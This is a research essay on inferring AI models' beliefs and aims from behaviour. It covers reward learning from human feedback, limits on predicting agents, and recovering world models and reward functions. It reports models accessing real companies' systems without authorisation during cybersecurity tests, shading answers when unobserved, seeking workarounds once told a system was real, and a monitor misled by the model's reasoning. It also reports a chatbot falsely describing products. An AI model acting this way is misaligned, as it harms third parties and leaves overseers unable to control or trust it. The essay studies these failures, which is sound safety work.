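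The bound on the error in the inferred reward has three parts. The first is sampling error, which halves when people make four times as many comparisons. The second comes from errors in the reconstructed beliefs, and the third from a term that stabilises the fit. A more accurate model of the world reduces the last two parts, but more comparisons do not. With the recommended setting, both shrink roughly in proportion to the square root of the belief error.

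This result also assumes that there are finitely many states, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the learned model is already close to the truth. Zolnouri and Cayci found the pattern predicted by the bounds in experiments with synthetic data. They analyse a fixed set of recordings, so the guarantees don't cover what happens when a newly trained system starts to behave differently.

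### Showing raters more

Developers can avoid some of these problems by showing raters more of what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how this changes people's ratings in an experiment with 200 participants. The participants shopped for a product that met a given requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could get information only by asking a chatbot. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and all participants rated the service again.

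One chatbot had learned from ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation. The other had learned from ratings that the simulated customer gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the decision. The averages were:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
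| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Measured benefit to the shopper (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two chatbots received similar immediate ratings. The experimenters had set the requirements in advance, so the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 probably reflects a change in what people believed about their purchase rather than in what they wanted. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution.

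Simulated outcomes can help even when inaccurate. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulated outcome does not depend on how the chatbot describes a product, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

Showing people more can also change which model fits their choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), some participants compared clips of behaviour with each clip's total reward displayed. A model based on total reward fitted their preferences better than it fitted those of a control group. However, people can infer from a displayed score what they are supposed to value as well as what happened, so this is weak evidence about what they would prefer if they were just shown more of the behaviour.

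For computer code, raters can run the programs instead of only reading them. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, built a platform for this and collected more than 4,700 comparisons. Most of the AI models they tested as judges matched the human raters' judgments more often when the models were given the results of running the code. The paper does not compare people who could run the code with people who could not.

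Even with this extra information, raters often had no clear preference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) classifies 41 percent of the comparisons on this platform as near-ties, against 17.6 percent on Chatbot Arena, where people mostly compare text. The two platforms differ in their tasks and AI models, so running the code may not be the cause of the higher rate. People also judge code by qualities such as readability and ease of maintenance, which running it doesn't fully reveal.

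The softmax model also assumes that raters have stable values to report, which may be false even when they see everything that happened. In experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), the experimenters swapped annotators' stated preferences, and the annotators did not notice.

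## Inferring the aims of AI models from what they do

After training an AI model on people's feedback, developers face the observer's problem again, with the model as the agent. They can watch what it does in tests, but they want to know what it will do elsewhere, which depends on both its beliefs and its aims.

### Why good data from one setting may not predict another

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much of an AI's behaviour an observer could predict under favourable conditions. They assume the AI has an internal model of what would happen if someone changed one part of the world, and that it picks the action with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume the AI is "grounded", meaning that it is right about what each action would lead to in the setting where the observer watches it. The observer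 has unlimited data from that setting, including the utility the AI receives.

In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. The data show how well each one works:

| Patients | Share of patients | A works | B works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy blood pressure | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Unhealthy blood pressure | 60% | 33% | 33% |

A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. The AI won't necessarily choose A for them. The patients in the first row may also differ from the others in ways such as fitness, and the data never show how the other 60 percent respond once a drug has changed their blood pressure. The AI has some belief about how they would respond, but its behaviour so far doesn't reveal it.

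At one extreme, it believes that A will fail for all of these patients and B will work for all of them, so it expects A to work for 40 percent of patients overall and B for 80 percent, and it chooses B. At the other extreme, it expects A to work for everyone and B for only 20 percent. The advantage it expects from A over B could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points. Every belief in this range fits the old data perfectly, so more data of the same kind would not narrow the range.

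With a different mix of patients, the observer could rule out B. If more than two thirds had healthy blood pressure to begin with, A would look better even under the belief least favourable to it. Bellot and colleagues prove that watching an AI that is grounded in several settings can also narrow the range. But if the observer knows only that the AI expects some change in blood pressure, but not which change, the observer can't rule out any choice.

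The range widens further if the observer is uncertain about the AI's aim. If the AI pursues its own notion of health, which counts at least 90 percent of real successes as successes, the range is −64 to +82 points. If the observer assumes nothing about how the AI's aim relates to the measured one, the range is −100 to +100 points.

These are worst-case limits, and a real AI may hold none of the extreme beliefs. A developer who treats such beliefs as improbable could make a more precise prediction, but it would depend on the developer's prior as well as on the AI's behaviour.

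### Recovering beliefs when the goals are known

The inference is easier if the observer chooses the agent's goals. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers an agent's goal from its policy and a model of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead infer the model of the world from the policy and the goal.

Their method gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot knows that a stiff door opens on 30 percent of pushes. We ask it to press a green or red button and then push the door 20 times. After pressing green, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times. After pressing red, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 5, it presses red, because the door has a 58 percent chance of opening more than five times. When $k$ is 6, it presses green, because the door has a 61 percent chance of opening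 six times or fewer. The switch shows that the robot expects about 6 openings in 20 pushes, or 30 percent.

Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that does well enough on such goals must encode an accurate model of its environment in its policy. The guaranteed accuracy improves as the agent masters longer goals. An agent that is good only at achieving immediate outcomes need not reveal any of these probabilities. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

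The proof assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world, so its procedure recovers how that world works. Richens and colleagues note that if the agent succeeds according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, even if they are false.

Either way, the method works only if the agent is pursuing the goals it was given. Suppose the robot also likes pressing the green button, as much as a 20-percentage-point increase in its chance of success. It will then press green when $k$ is 5, and the observer will conclude that it expects the door to open on only 25 percent of pushes. The method therefore gives little help to an observer who suspects that an AI has aims of its own.

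*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the state. The extension requires that the agents achieve more than half of the best possible success rate and that their goals refer to the true state. If the goals refer only to what an agent observes, it may be able to succeed without knowing how the hidden part of the world works.

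### Recovering reward functions from language models

Some researchers have tried to recover a language model's unknown aims from the text it writes. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid writing toxic text. They then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's and fitted a reward function that scored the trained model's answers higher.

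The recovered reward functions correctly classified 84 percent of texts as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one, although the paper's abstract gives a best figure of 85 percent. These scores were slightly better than those of the reward function used in training. The recovered functions are useful toxicity classifiers, but this is weak evidence that they match the models' real incentives, because a perfect copy of the training reward would have made the same mistakes.

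A single recovered reward function also doesn't show how many others would fit the behaviour. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate a probability distribution over reward functions and check whether it narrows as they add data. They then retrain the original model with the average of the final distribution as its reward. In their tests, this reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did.

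Both methods score each text on the text alone, without modelling what the language model believes. This may be adequate for toxicity, which is mostly visible in the wording. But if a model recommends a dangerous medicine, it may wrongly believe that the medicine is safe, or it may know the danger and give it little weight. Both methods would infer the same high reward for the recommendation in either case. Bou and colleagues' distribution could become very narrow without distinguishing the two cases, because it covers only rewards, not combinations of rewards and beliefs.

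*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using models of human reasoning as a benchmark for recovered rewards. This would show how much those rewards depend on assumptions about how an agent thinks.

### A false belief or too little concern about harm

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions stated that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

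Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It thought at the time that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The other reading is that the models gave too little weight to the harm they might do.

Both readings can fit the same actions, because belief and cost can offset each other, as they did for Dr Adams and Dr Brown. Anthropic therefore looked for evidence about the belief itself. The most serious incident involved the model Claude Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence as real in only 1 percent of its steps. This suggests that it could recognise the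 signs but interpreted them with a bias. The comparison may overstate the bias, because the model in the incident also had instructions that gave it a reason to expect a simulation.

Its answers to questions are harder to explain as honest mistakes. It admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers when told its operators would not read them, compared with 13 percent otherwise. In one exchange, it put the chance that a target was real at 5 percent. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent.

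The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point in the incident, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model described it as real or possibly real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model took the unauthorised action as often as before, in about 45 percent of replays. Telling the model plainly that the system was real stopped that action completely, although in 22 percent of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

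This rules out complete indifference to harm, but it doesn't show how much weight the model gave to harm, because the model could say that a system might be real while thinking that very unlikely. A fixed belief and a fixed cost function may not describe the model well anyway. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it in 90 percent of replays when given immediately before its next step, but in only 40 percent when given three steps earlier.

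In another incident, the crucial belief was about permission. Claude Opus 4.7 usually said that its target was a real company and that it was authorised to access the company's systems. Changing one belief at a time showed which of them mattered:

| Change to the evidence | Replays in which the model accessed the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
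| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A direct instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

This works like the sign that separated Tate from Upton. The model's behaviour depended on whether it believed it had permission, but it had hardly checked that belief. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it always admitted that nobody had.

Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It found no evidence that they had goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to hide what they did. It also said it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic was judging its own models, and it has given the evaluator METR access to the records for an independent investigation.

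On this account, belief and cost were linked in Claude Mythos 5. Its aim of finishing the task seems to have affected what it concluded about the world, somewhat as a heavier handle affected what people reported about moving dots. An observer who takes the model's stated belief as given would then use that belief to explain behaviour that partly reflects the model's aims.

Tests of these tendencies have a similar problem. In simulated versions of the incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. Whenever they did, they had expressed the correct belief that the situation was at least partly fake. Anthropic also warns that models may recognise a test and behave better because of it, so tests could make a model look either more or less dangerous than it would be elsewhere.

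### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can look for an AI's beliefs in its internal activity as well as in its behaviour. This could help because models that act identically may represent the situation differently. It also doesn't rely on the model's own account, which can be misleading. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1 percent of Claude Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it could not, because the reasoning had led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

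Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into plain-language descriptions. Of the 234 steps in which Claude Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, 44 had a description indicating that the surroundings were real. The researchers regard this as only weak evidence that the model had unspoken doubts, because the tool can generate false descriptions. Some descriptions are also ambiguous. One description, that the model was "building a justification for continuing", may have summarised the text the model was writing at the time, which argued for continuing.

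Internal readings therefore need checks of their own. Anthropic ran one on another model from the incidents. The tool found signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers in which that model said it would not attack real targets but carried on with its task. It found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This is encouraging, but 10 answers are few, and the two groups also differed in what the model wrote.

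A stronger check is to alter a model's internal representation of a fact and see whether the model acts as though the fact had changed. Richens and colleagues describe this as a standard method. But they warn that when researchers train a separate program to read a model's internal activity, some of the knowledge it finds may be in that program rather than the model.

Internal evidence is still worth using, because without it the observer has to assume what the model believed, and a wrong assumption leads to a wrong estimate of the model's aims. If a well-tested reading of the model's internal state showed that it put the chance of a system being real at 50% when it went ahead, the observer could conclude that the model gave the harm less weight than finishing its task.
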